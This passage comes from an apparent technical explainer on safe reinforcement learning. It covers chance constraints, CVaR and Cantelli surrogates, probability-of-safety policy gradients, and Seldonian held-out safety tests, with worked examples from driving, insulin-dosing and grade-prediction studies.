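However, the guarantee weakens over time. A 1% limit per step allows an average of up to 10,000 unsafe states over a million training steps. Pfrommer and colleagues avoided all violations over a million steps by defining the safe region as slightly smaller than it really was.

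Where a single failure is serious, the limit should cover the whole trajectory, which control theorists call a joint chance constraint. This is especially demanding for a system that runs forever, since any constant nonzero risk per step eventually leads to a violation. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows that the chance of a first violation at each step must shrink fast enough that its sum over all steps stays within α. A system that settles towards a safe resting point can achieve this, even if a single disturbance can be arbitrarily large.

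### Converting the limit into an average

Most researchers use approximations or extra assumptions instead of training directly on a whole-trajectory constraint, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A common approximation relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one violation is no larger than the sum of the chances of violation at each step.

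The cap on unsafe steps from Chen and colleagues, α divided by the number of steps, follows from this inequality. In a trajectory of T + 1 steps, it requires an expected share of safe steps of at least

1 − α/(T + 1)

Any trajectory with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so its share of safe steps is at most 1 − 1/(T + 1). If more than a fraction α of trajectories had a violation, the expected share would fall below the limit of 1 − α/(T + 1). With 100 steps and α = 5%, the policy must be safe in 99.95% of steps on average to guarantee that at least 95% of trajectories are safe throughout.

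According to *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), an earlier source of this approach, keeping 95% of steps safe is necessary but not sufficient to satisfy the chance constraint. The constraint is therefore stricter than requiring 95% of steps to be safe, but looser than requiring 99.95%.

Chen and colleagues use this to bound the reward that the conversion loses. Let V_share be the best average reward under the 99.95% limit, V_chance the best under the chance constraint, and λ* the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the 99.95% limit. Then

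V_share ≤ V_chance ≤ V_share + λ* · αT/(T + 1)

The first inequality holds because every policy that meets the 99.95% limit also meets the chance constraint. The second holds because relaxing the limit from 99.95% to 95% admits every policy that meets the chance constraint, which raises the best reward to at least V_chance. The multiplier λ* is the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit begins to relax, and each further relaxation adds no more than the one before. The total gain is therefore at most λ* times the size of the relaxation, which is αT/(T + 1), or 0.0495 in this example. If λ* is 10, the conversion lowers the best reward by at most about half a unit.

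The bound is small when safety is easy to achieve, because λ* is then small. Lowering α does not always shrink the bound, since a stricter limit can raise λ*.

The same quantity, λ* · αT/(T + 1), bounds the duality gap. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies to average costs, so it does not cover the chance constraint directly, because the probability of a violation-free trajectory is not the average of a sum over steps. But that probability is never higher than the expected share of safe steps. Replacing it with that share therefore cannot lower the Lagrangian's value, and the result is the Lagrangian of the problem with the 95% limit, which has no gap. It follows that the lowest value of the dual function for the chance constraint is at most V_chance + λ* · αT/(T + 1). Both bounds assume that the policy can represent any rule for choosing actions, and a neural network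 adds an approximation error.

### Why the violation rate is hard to train on

Training on the violation rate itself avoids the loss from conversion, but the rate is hard to optimise. With a threshold of 5, a response with a cost of 4.9 counts as 0 and one with a cost of 5.1 counts as 1. Neural networks learn by following slopes, but this count is a step function, which has no slope on either side of the threshold.

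The violation rate also depends on how costs combine within a trajectory. For example, a task might have two steps, each offering a risky action with a cost of 1 and a safe action with a cost of 0. A trajectory violates the threshold if its total cost exceeds 1.5, which happens only when the agent takes the risky action twice. A policy that takes the risky action only at the first step never violates the threshold, and neither does one that takes it only at the second. A third policy chooses between the actions independently at each step, with equal probability. It takes each action as often as an equal mix of the first two policies would, and its average cost is also 1, but 25% of its trajectories violate the threshold.

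The third policy is unsafe even though it lies halfway between two safe policies, so the set of policies that satisfy a chance constraint is not always convex. A constraint on average cost avoids this problem because average cost depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state.

The usual method for computing expected cost does not work for the probability of a violation, for a related reason. It uses a Bellman recursion, which computes a state's expected future cost from the expected future costs of the states that may follow. The recursion can ignore past costs because they only add a constant to the expected total. But past costs can change whether a later action causes a violation. In the two-step task, a risky action at the second step always causes a violation if the first action was risky, and never does otherwise.

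A limit on the whole policy's failure probability also means that a policy that takes more risk in one situation has to take less in others, even if the situations are otherwise unrelated. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) removes this dependence by deriving a separate limit for each possible history, so that meeting all of them guarantees the overall limit. Its planning algorithm and variants earned on average a few percent less than the best possible reward, and one problem with more than 10¹³ states took three minutes.

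### A gradient for the probability of safety

There is a way to train on the violation rate without finding a slope for the step function. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived the formula

∇P(safe) = E[G · Σ ∇log π(a | s)]

where G is 1 if every step of the trajectory is safe and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the actions in the trajectory. It assumes that the starting state is safe.

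The probability of safety is the sum of the probabilities of all safe trajectories. Training changes how likely each trajectory is, but not whether it is safe, so G does not have to be differentiable. The gradient of a trajectory's probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm is a sum of one term for each action and one for each response of the environment, and only the action terms depend on the policy. In practice, the developer samples trajectories and makes the actions in the safe ones more likely.

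This is REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm, with G in place of the total reward. Ordinary REINFORCE can leave out rewards that came before an action, but this version needs the whole trajectory because no later action can undo an early violation. A trajectory with a violation contributes nothing to the estimate, so a policy that almost always fails learns to be safe very slowly.

Chen and colleagues later introduced an actor-critic form, which learns to estimate future safety while it trains the policy. It replaces G with the estimated probability that the trajectory will remain safe, or with zero if the trajectory has already been unsafe. If an agent crashes at step 61, its first 60 steps still contribute. They prove that these weights vary less than G does, but they do not prove the same for the full gradient. The method also depends on how accurately it estimates future safety.

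Both forms work with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which rises by η(1 − α) after a trajectory with a violation and falls by ηα after a safe one. With α = 5%, a violation raises λ 19 times as much as a safe trajectory lowers it, so λ stays level on average when exactly 5% of trajectories are violations. Chen and colleagues prove that if each round finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ, the policies produced during training meet the limit on average and come close to the best reward. In their experiments, they took only one gradient step per round. The proof does not guarantee that the last policy meets the limit, a weakness it shares with ordinary dual ascent.

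### Navigation and landing experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent crossing a square map with five obstacles. They required at least 95% of trajectories to avoid every obstacle. In five training runs of 250,000 episodes each, both the REINFORCE and actor-critic forms converged to 95% safety, but the actor-critic form converged faster and with less variation. The multiplier settled near 20 for REINFORCE and near 10 for the actor-critic form. Both forms were solving the same problem, so the difference suggests that the actor-critic's estimate of safety, a simple function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, changed the size of its gradients.

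They then trained policies on the same map with fixed penalties, some on the probability of an unsafe trajectory and others on the share of unsafe steps. They tried a range of weights and tested the resulting policies on 500 fresh episodes. At the same level of safety, penalising the probability led to higher average reward. The result was similar with a single large obstacle, 100 steps instead of 20, and a less flexible policy. No multiplier changed during training in these comparisons, so the improvement came from what the penalty measured.

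Their comparisons between multiplier methods are harder to interpret. In a simulated moon landing, the craft had to stay below a speed limit for the whole descent in 95% of attempts. Over ten training runs, the average safety was:

| Training method | Landings within the speed limit throughout |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Multiplier on the share of safe steps | 89.0% |
| Multiplier on the probability of safety, REINFORCE | 93.3% |
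| Multiplier on the probability of safety, actor-critic | 95.3% |

The actor-critic policy also earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained one. But a policy that met the converted limit would have been safe in at least 95% of landings, so the policies trained on the share of safe steps must have missed that limit or been trained to meet a looser one. The experiment shows that they ended up less safe, but not how much reward a policy loses by meeting the converted limit.

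Chen and colleagues also ran two tasks from Safety Gym. With a simulated car, the actor-critic method reached 99.1% safety and a return of 14.6, compared with 89.4% and 7.9 for a standard multiplier method. With a simpler robot, the two methods' returns were 6.8 and 5.6 respectively, a small difference given standard deviations of about 6.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The agent in the two-step task could toss a coin to choose its first action, then take the opposite action at the second step. Its average cost would still be 1 and it would never violate the threshold, but it would have to remember its first action.

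Researchers provide this memory by adding a remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at τ and falls by the cost of each action. A trajectory violates the threshold if its budget drops below zero. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) similarly adds a running record of past costs to the state.

Lu and Yi show that the violation probability has its own Bellman recursion. For a given state, budget and step, the probability is the average of the violation probabilities at the next step, after subtracting the current cost from the budget. They round the budget down and the costs up, so that the computed probability is never too low. They also use this recursion to bound the amount of data needed.

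If costs are discounted by a factor γ per step, the agent must also divide the remaining budget by γ at each step, because a cost at the next step uses up only γ times as much of the budget as the same cost now. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this kind of update to train policies from a fixed dataset. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sauté RL uses the remaining budget to try to satisfy the constraint with probability one, which corresponds to α = 0.

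The main drawback is the size of the table required. A task with 1,000 states, 100 budget levels and 100 steps needs 10 million entries, and a second constraint with its own 100 levels would raise that to a billion. Larger problems therefore require neural networks or other approximations, which can weaken the guarantees.

If each step is either safe or unsafe, a flag can replace the budget. Cordiano and colleagues use a flag that records whether the trajectory has been safe so far, and they assign a cost of 1 only at the first violation. A trajectory can incur this cost at most once, so its expected total equals the probability of a violation. The bound from Boole's inequality instead sums the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, so a trajectory is counted once for each unsafe step. If 0.5% of a policy's 100-step runs are unsafe at every step and the rest are safe throughout, that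 bound is 0.5, while the expected first-violation cost is 0.005.

A flag that records whether a violation has happened turns a whole-trajectory chance constraint into an ordinary limit on an expected cost. Cordiano and colleagues prove that the resulting problem has no duality gap and that, given a model of the system, their version of dual ascent converges to a single policy that is both optimal and within the limit. Chen and colleagues' bound allows for a gap because their policies depend only on the current state, which doesn't record whether a violation has already happened.

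A policy that tracks whether it has already failed can exploit that information. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, point out that developers usually minimise running costs over all trajectories, including the unsafe ones. If a crash ends a quadcopter's energy use, the policy with the lowest running cost may crash as often as the constraint allows to save energy. They instead minimise the running cost of safe trajectories only. This removes the incentive to fail, but a chance constraint still does not limit how much further harm follows the first violation.

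### Smooth upper bounds on the count

Another option is to replace the yes-or-no count with a smoother function that is never below it. If the average of that function is at most α, so is the violation rate.

An exponential surrogate is exp((C − τ)/s), where s sets how gradually it rises. It equals 1 at the threshold τ and grows quickly beyond it. A ramp surrogate is zero up to τ − s, rises linearly to 1 at τ, and can then keep rising or stay at 1.

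These bounds can be much higher than the true rate. For the model at the start of this section, with a cost of 9 in 10% of responses and 0 in the rest, the lowest bounds on the share above τ = 5 are:

| Method | Bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Exponential, s = 3.72 | 53% |
| Cantelli's inequality | 30% |
| Ramp that keeps rising, s = 5 | 18% |
| Ramp that stays at 1, s = 5 | 10% |

With s = τ, the ramp that keeps rising equals C/τ, so it gives the same 18% as Markov's inequality. The ramp that stays at 1 is exact here, but it is flat above the threshold, so training gets no slope from the worst responses. The exponential has a slope everywhere, but extreme costs can dominate it. With s = 3.72, a single response with a cost of 20 counts as much as 56 responses exactly at the threshold.

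Cantelli's inequality uses only the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost. For a threshold above the mean, it bounds the violation rate by

σ² / (σ² + (τ − μ)²)

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds a training method on this bound because the bound stays stable when violations are rare. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, 77% of batches of 256 trajectories contain no violations, so counting violations in those batches gives an estimate of zero. The mean and variance use every trajectory, even those below the threshold. This helps when most trajectories have some cost, but if almost all of them have a cost of exactly zero, the mean and variance also depend on rare events.

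### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of cases. Its formula, in the notation used here, is

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α }

The best ν is the value at risk, the cost that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. Chow and colleagues use α for what is 1 − α here, so their "95%" refers to the worst 5%.

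Requiring CVaR_α(C) ≤ τ guarantees that at most a fraction α of cases exceed τ. If more did, the worst fraction α would all have costs above τ, so their average would also be above τ. However, a policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the CVaR constraint. Suppose 0.5% of responses have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of 0. With τ = 5 and α = 1%, this satisfies the chance constraint, but the average cost of the worst 1% is 500.

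For costs that are never negative, CVaR is also at most the average cost divided by α, an inequality that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses. Capping the average cost at ατ therefore guarantees the CVaR limit, which guarantees the chance constraint. The model whose every response costs 0.9 fails the cap of 0.05 but easily passes the CVaR limit, because its worst 1% of responses also average 0.9.

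CVaR is most useful when costs vary in size. If a cost is always 0 or 1, limiting CVaR to any τ below 1 is the same as capping the average cost at ατ. Chow and colleagues recommend a chance constraint where there is a clear failure state, such as a collision, and CVaR where rare losses can be very large, as in finance.

CVaR is easier to train on than a count because it rewards a policy for reducing a cost from 1,000 to 500. Chow and colleagues adjust the policy, ν and a Lagrange multiplier together, at different speeds, and prove that the policy converges to at least a local optimum. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) instead updates the policy while keeping ν and λ fixed. In both cases, the gradient of the CVaR term depends only on trajectories with a cost above ν. Those are about one in a hundred trajectories when α = 1%, so CVaR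 also becomes noisy when α is small.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes several methods that try to estimate the tail more efficiently. One of them, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, assumes that total cost has a Gaussian distribution, which gives CVaR a simple formula. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong. For the model with a cost of 9 in 10% of responses, the formula puts the average of the worst 10% at 5.6, when the true average is 9. Other methods avoid the assumption by learning many quantiles of the cost distribution, but they need fresh data from the current policy for each update.

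### Comparing penalties, multipliers and constraints

Many of these methods use a Lagrange multiplier, which can oscillate just as it does when the constraint is on average cost. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies proportional-integral control to a chance constraint. A fixed penalty can also target the probability of a violation, as in the navigation experiments. Comparing "penalties" with "chance constraints" therefore confuses the choice of which quantity to control with the choice of how to set its weight.

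*Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) compared several combinations on a simulated driving task. A car earns reward for driving fast and staying close to the car in front, whose position varies at random. The gap must stay above two metres for 80 consecutive steps (eight seconds) with a probability of either 90% or 99.9%.

The paper's own method uses a known model of the cars to simulate 8,192 trajectories per update and counts how many are safe. If the share of safe trajectories is below the target, it adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall. Otherwise, it adds no penalty. To find a direction that improves safety, it uses the expected number of unsafe steps, replacing the step function that counts them with a sigmoid. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at the threshold, so it is not an upper bound on the number of unsafe steps. That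 matters less here because the size of the penalty depends on the actual count of safe trajectories.

Peng and colleagues compared this with fixed-penalty methods that use the same model, with penalties of 10 and 20, and with a model-free multiplier method that uses Boole's inequality. They also tested stochastic model predictive control, which plans ahead, and a shield, which corrects unsafe actions. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem at every step and use Boole's inequality.

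| Method | Safe, 90% target | Reward, 90% target | Safe, 99.9% target | Reward, 99.9% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' method | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |
| Multiplier with Boole's inequality | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0.18% | 196.10 | 0.18% | 196.10 |
| Fixed penalty of 20 | 100.00% | 43.07 | 100.00% | 43.07 |
| Model predictive control | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 |
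| Shield | 91.84% | 42.67 | 91.89% | 42.65 |

The fixed penalties show the same abrupt switch as the answer-or-refuse example. Lowering the weight from 20 to 10 took the policy from complete safety to almost none, and Peng and colleagues could not find a weight that gave 90% safety. But for the 99.9% target, the penalty of 20 did almost as well as their method. A fixed weight can be good enough when a developer wants as few violations as possible, but it is much less suitable for reaching a particular intermediate rate.

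The multiplier method probably earned a low reward in large part because it had no model. Peng and colleagues attribute the low reward to Boole's inequality, which made the method's policy far safer than the 90% target required, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Model predictive control used the same inequality and still earned 43.50, about 13% less than Peng and colleagues' method. The multiplier method also earned far less than the others at the 99.9% target, where it was less safe than most of them.

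At the stricter target, the multiplier method failed in 0.57% of trajectories, nearly six times the permitted rate. Boole's inequality guarantees the target only for policies that satisfy the converted limit, and this one did not. The new method also fell slightly short, at 99.88%. Peng and colleagues argue that small shortfalls make little difference and report fluctuations of up to half a percentage point. A fluctuation of that size is minor at a 90% target, but at 99.9% it could mean six times as many failures as the developer allowed.

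## Testing a policy on held-out data before releasing it

In the driving experiment, Peng and colleagues' method and the multiplier method both missed their 99.9% safety target. A developer can catch such shortfalls by testing the finished policy on data not used to train it. Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithms make this test the last step of training and release no policy if the candidate fails.

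### From a harm measure to a release decision

The user supplies δ and the harm measure g, which must not exceed zero. Setting g = E[C] − τ limits the average cost, and setting g = P(C > τ) − α limits how often harm occurs. The user only needs to know how to score individual outcomes, not the value of g for any policy. *AI Safety*, the UMass researchers' own overview, suggests that a medical researcher could, for example, go through past blood-sugar readings and mark the ones that fell too low.

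The procedure then has four steps:

1. Split the data into a training part, D₁, and a test part, D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use D₂ to compute an upper bound, U, which is at least as high as the candidate's true g with probability 1 − δ or more.
4. Release the candidate if U is zero or less. Otherwise, return No Solution Found.

The second step, candidate selection, searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those likely to pass the test. For each policy, it uses D₁ to predict U, allowing for the size of D₂. Thomas and colleagues double the margin of error in this prediction, because underestimating U would lead to candidates that often fail the test.

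A search over many policies also tends to find some that look safe on D₁ partly by luck. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), which describes a similar procedure, reports that with few trajectories the search tends to pick a policy that is predicted to pass the safety test easily but then fails it. Both papers use a fifth of the data for D₁ and the rest for D₂. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could choose a better split for each problem.

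### Why the guarantee holds

To prove this, suppose first that D₁ is fixed, which also fixes the candidate. D₂ is independent of D₁, so the bound is valid for this candidate, which means that U is below the candidate's true g with probability at most δ.

If the candidate's g is zero or less, both releasing it and returning No Solution Found are safe. If its g is positive, the candidate is unsafe, and the procedure releases it only when U is zero or less. U is then below the true g, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds for every possible D₁, so the overall probability of releasing an unsafe policy is also at most δ.

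The proof holds whether the developer trained the candidate with a fixed penalty, a Lagrange multiplier, a chance-constrained method or anything else, as long as D₂ had no influence on training. One of Thomas and colleagues' algorithms includes a fixed penalty in candidate selection. A badly chosen penalty weight can make that algorithm less useful or make it return No Solution Found more often, but it cannot raise the failure probability above δ.

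Testing only one candidate matters. If a developer tested 1,000 unsafe policies on D₂, each could have a 5% chance of passing, so at least one would probably pass, and the developer would release the best of those that did.

### Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t

The safety test needs a formula for the upper bound. Suppose D₂ contains m independent costs between 0 and b, with a sample average of C̄ and a sample standard deviation of s. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true average cost by

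C̄ + b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

This is valid for any distribution of costs within the range. The bound from Student's t-test is

C̄ + t · s / √m

where t depends on δ and m, and is about 1.65 for δ = 5% and a large sample. It is exact if the costs are normally distributed, and approximate if only their average is close to normal.

Suppose a cost model scores responses from 0 to 1, the limit on the average cost is 0.05, and δ is 5%. On 1,000 held-out responses, a candidate has an average cost of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

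| | Hoeffding | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| Margin of error | 0.0387 | 0.0052 |
| Upper bound | 0.0687 | 0.0352 |
| Output with a limit of 0.05 | No Solution Found | Candidate released |

Hoeffding's margin is more than seven times as wide as the t bound's because it allows for the most spread-out costs possible, half at 0 and half at 1. The t bound uses the sample's spread, which is much smaller. With the same average cost, the candidate would need about 3,750 test responses to pass under Hoeffding's inequality.

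The t bound can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. Suppose 0.2% of a policy's responses have a cost of 1, the rest have a cost of 0, and the limit on the average cost is 0.001. The true average is twice the limit, but 13.5% of samples of 1,000 responses contain no harmful response. In those samples the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the t bound is zero and the policy passes. The failure probability is therefore nearly three times the intended 5%. This policy would never pass a test based on Hoeffding's inequality with 1,000 responses, but neither would a perfectly safe one, because the test's margin alone is far above the limit. When every cost is 0 or 1, an exact binomial bound is better than either.

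Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as an exactly normal average. They defend such algorithms by pointing out that scientists routinely use t-tests, even in high-risk medical research, but they say researchers should state the assumptions openly. In their view, researchers should not call a t-test algorithm fully Seldonian by limiting its stated scope to normally distributed data, because real data will rarely be normally distributed.

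In a simulated hiring problem, an algorithm predicted applicants' aptitude from a résumé score. The constraint limited the gap between two groups' average prediction errors to 0.1, and δ, the allowed probability of returning a solution that violates the constraint, was 5%. The version using Hoeffding's inequality needed data from about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, and it never returned an unfair one. The version using Student's t-test needed about 10,000 and returned an unfair solution less than 5% of the time.

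Ordinary regression produced an average gap of 0.67 in the same problem. More data would not have reduced it, because the most accurate prediction shrinks every résumé score towards zero by a third, which underrates the group with the higher average aptitude and overrates the other. Adding a penalty with a fixed weight of about 4.9 reduced the average gap to 0.1. But penalised regression always returns a solution, so with small datasets it often returned one whose gap was above the limit.

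### Testing a new policy with an old policy's data

The safety test requires information about how the candidate would behave. A language-model developer can get this information by running the candidate on held-out prompts before any user sees it, as Chittepu and colleagues do. But an insulin-pump developer wants to avoid trying the candidate on a patient until it has passed the test.

Importance sampling lets the developer use data from the old policy instead. It multiplies each trajectory's total cost by a weight, which Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, writes as a product over the steps of the trajectory:

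weight = ∏ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Importance sampling weights each trajectory's cost by the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the actions. The average weighted cost under the old policy equals the average cost under the new one, as long as the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

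The weights vary more as trajectories get longer. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time, each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8.

| Steps | Average weight | Variance of the weight | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.48 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 49.5 | 83 million |

A 100-step trajectory that takes each of the two actions 50 times has an importance weight of 0.13. The average weight is still 1 because a few rare trajectories have enormous weights. Hoeffding's inequality is useless here because its margin is proportional to the largest possible value.

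The t-test gives a smaller margin, but the skewed weights violate its assumption. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that the weights' heavy upper tails make confidence intervals hard to estimate, and that earlier researchers described policies that passed a t-test as only "semi-safe". Reward estimates often err on the cautious side, because a sample that misses the rare large weights makes the new policy look worse than it is. If the estimate is of a cost instead, the same sample makes the policy look safer than it is.

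Thomas and two co-authors had already derived a lower bound on reward for such heavy-tailed estimates in 2015, but it can be loose. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) finds that the bound stayed close to zero at every sample size tested, and says that a tight bound can require 10 million trajectories.

The problem also gets worse as the new policy moves away from the one that generated the data. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies a t-test to importance-weighted estimates of safety and warns that making many updates with the same trajectories can be catastrophic.

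An alternative is to learn a model of the environment and bound the model's error, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. This avoids the product of ratios, but the guarantee is only as good as that bound. The *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists a model-based algorithm among later developments.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested their framework on data from 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. They defined unfairness as the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women, and limited it to 0.05 with δ = 5%.

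| Method | Difference in average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty weight of 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty weight of 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |

The three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm kept the difference within the limit and always returned a solution, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. A penalty weight of 1 also brought the difference within the limit, so the difficulty with penalties was again finding the right weight.

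This experiment is weak evidence about δ. Thomas and colleagues trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out one student each time, so the training sets were almost identical. Testing how often a procedure fails requires datasets that differ much more.

In a second experiment that comes closer to this, the task was to predict whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. Thomas and colleagues drew new training data for each of 250 trials at every sample size. Their Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for all five definitions. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair classifiers when training data were scarce, even under definitions they were designed for. The Seldonian algorithms were sometimes less accurate, and with little data they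 often returned no solution.

### Adjusting insulin doses

The diabetes experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Before each meal, the policy recommends a dose of

(blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

where CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. A physician proposes a range for each, and on each day the patient uses a pair of values drawn at random from those ranges. The algorithm can then narrow the ranges to one of 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of the original size.

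This design avoids the long product of ratios because the algorithm compares ways of choosing the day's settings, not individual doses, so each day has a single weight. Because the settings are drawn uniformly at random, a candidate's estimate in the version of importance sampling that Thomas and colleagues used is the average result on the days whose settings fell within its region. With 75 days of data, each candidate's estimate averages about 19 days. Thomas and colleagues also used a second, imperfect patient simulation to reduce the noise in these estimates.

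Because there were only 27 candidates, the algorithm tested each one on all the data instead of splitting it. It divided δ by 28 to cover the 27 candidates and the estimate for the physician's original ranges. Each bound therefore had a failure probability of about 0.18%, and the total failure probability was at most 5%. The algorithm was quasi-Seldonian because it used t-tests.

The standard algorithm used the same estimates and returned the candidate with the highest estimated reward. That reward penalised deviations below the target twice as heavily as those above it. But picking the highest of 27 noisy estimates favours candidates whose estimates are too high by chance, which helps to explain why the algorithm so often made low blood sugar more common. The algorithm needed about 75 days of data to reduce the risk of this to 5%.

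The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data, often after about 75 days, and always after about five months. It had no failures in 200 trials at each amount of data, so for any one amount, the failure probability is below about 1.5% at 95% confidence. Results were similar for all ten simulated adults in the software, with failure rates well below 5%.

However, the new policies often increased the time patients spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When Thomas and colleagues limited high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 candidates and found that each would have either broken this limit or lowered the reward.

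### When No Solution Found is safe

The proof counts No Solution Found as a safe output, but it is safe only if the policy that stays in use is safe. In the insulin study, the patient then keeps the physician's original ranges, which include settings that cause frequent low blood sugar. The guarantee is therefore only that the algorithm will not make the problem worse. If a hospital's existing dosing policy is dangerous, the algorithm could return No Solution Found every month while that policy continues to harm patients.

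Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit problems with no acceptable fallback. They also point out that an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found satisfies every constraint, and they say designers should give such an algorithm a low score and aim for one that returns solutions more often.

If a fallback policy exists, the developer can at least require that a new policy be no worse than the fallback in several respects at once. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an algorithm by Satija and colleagues that applies this requirement to every objective the user names. But as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) emphasises, a Seldonian algorithm cannot take an unsafe policy from another source and make it safe.

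### What a pass says about the released policy

δ covers all attempts, including those that release nothing, so it is not the chance that a released policy is unsafe. That chance also depends on how many of the candidates were unsafe.

Suppose safe candidates pass the test 80% of the time and unsafe ones pass 5% of the time. If 20% of candidates are unsafe, about 1.5% of the released policies are unsafe. If 90% of candidates are unsafe, 36% of the released policies are unsafe, even though only 4.5% of all attempts release an unsafe policy.

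Stating the probability that a released policy is safe would require a prior estimate of how often training produces unsafe candidates. Thomas and colleagues considered constraining the probability the algorithm assigns to a policy being safe, but rejected this partly because a search over many policies could then return unsafe ones with high probability. They mention a Bayesian version of the framework as a possible extension.

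When costs are spread fairly evenly over responses, the unsafe policies that pass are usually close to the limit. In the earlier t-test example, with a limit of 0.05, a policy with a true average cost of 0.052 would pass about 1% of the time, and one with an average of 0.055 less than 0.1% of the time. When harm is rare and severe, a policy far over the limit can pass much more often, as with the earlier policy whose average cost was twice the limit and which still passed 13.5% of the time.

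### Retraining until something passes

A developer whose candidate fails will want to change the training and try again. But if ten unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If training never produces a safe candidate, a developer who keeps retrying will eventually release an unsafe one.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because they share data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a forerunner of the Seldonian framework, proposed an algorithm that improves a policy repeatedly. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the paper's bound on the total risk after k rounds to kδ, which is 50% for ten rounds with δ = 5%. Thomas noted that no one had shown whether the lower figure of 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ also holds when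 the rounds share training data.

The simplest correction is to fix the maximum number of attempts, k, in advance and run each test at δ/k. For ten attempts and δ = 5%, each test has a failure probability of 0.5%. This loosens the bounds only modestly. In the earlier example, the t bound rises from 0.0352 to 0.0382, so the policy still passes, and Hoeffding's margin grows by a third.

A developer who cannot set a maximum number of tests can instead run test number j at an error level of δ/(j(j + 1)). With δ = 5%, the levels are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5%.

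Collecting fresh test data for every attempt keeps each test valid, but the chance of passing an unsafe policy still grows with the number of attempts, so each of k tests still needs a smaller δ, such as δ/k. The same D₂ can serve for all k tests if the developer learns only that a candidate failed and stops at the first pass. The second candidate is then whatever the developer would train after one failure, and the third is whatever they would train after two. D₂ does not influence this list of candidates, so each unsafe candidate on it has at most a δ/k chance of passing. If the developer sees the value of U or reads the harmful responses, the next candidate can adapt to D₂, and this argument no longer works.

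Thomas and colleagues mention two more advanced tools. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold at once, however often the developer checks them, so the developer can test repeatedly as data arrive. A reusable holdout limits how much each test reveals about the test data, typically by adding noise to the results, to keep later candidates from overfitting to that data.

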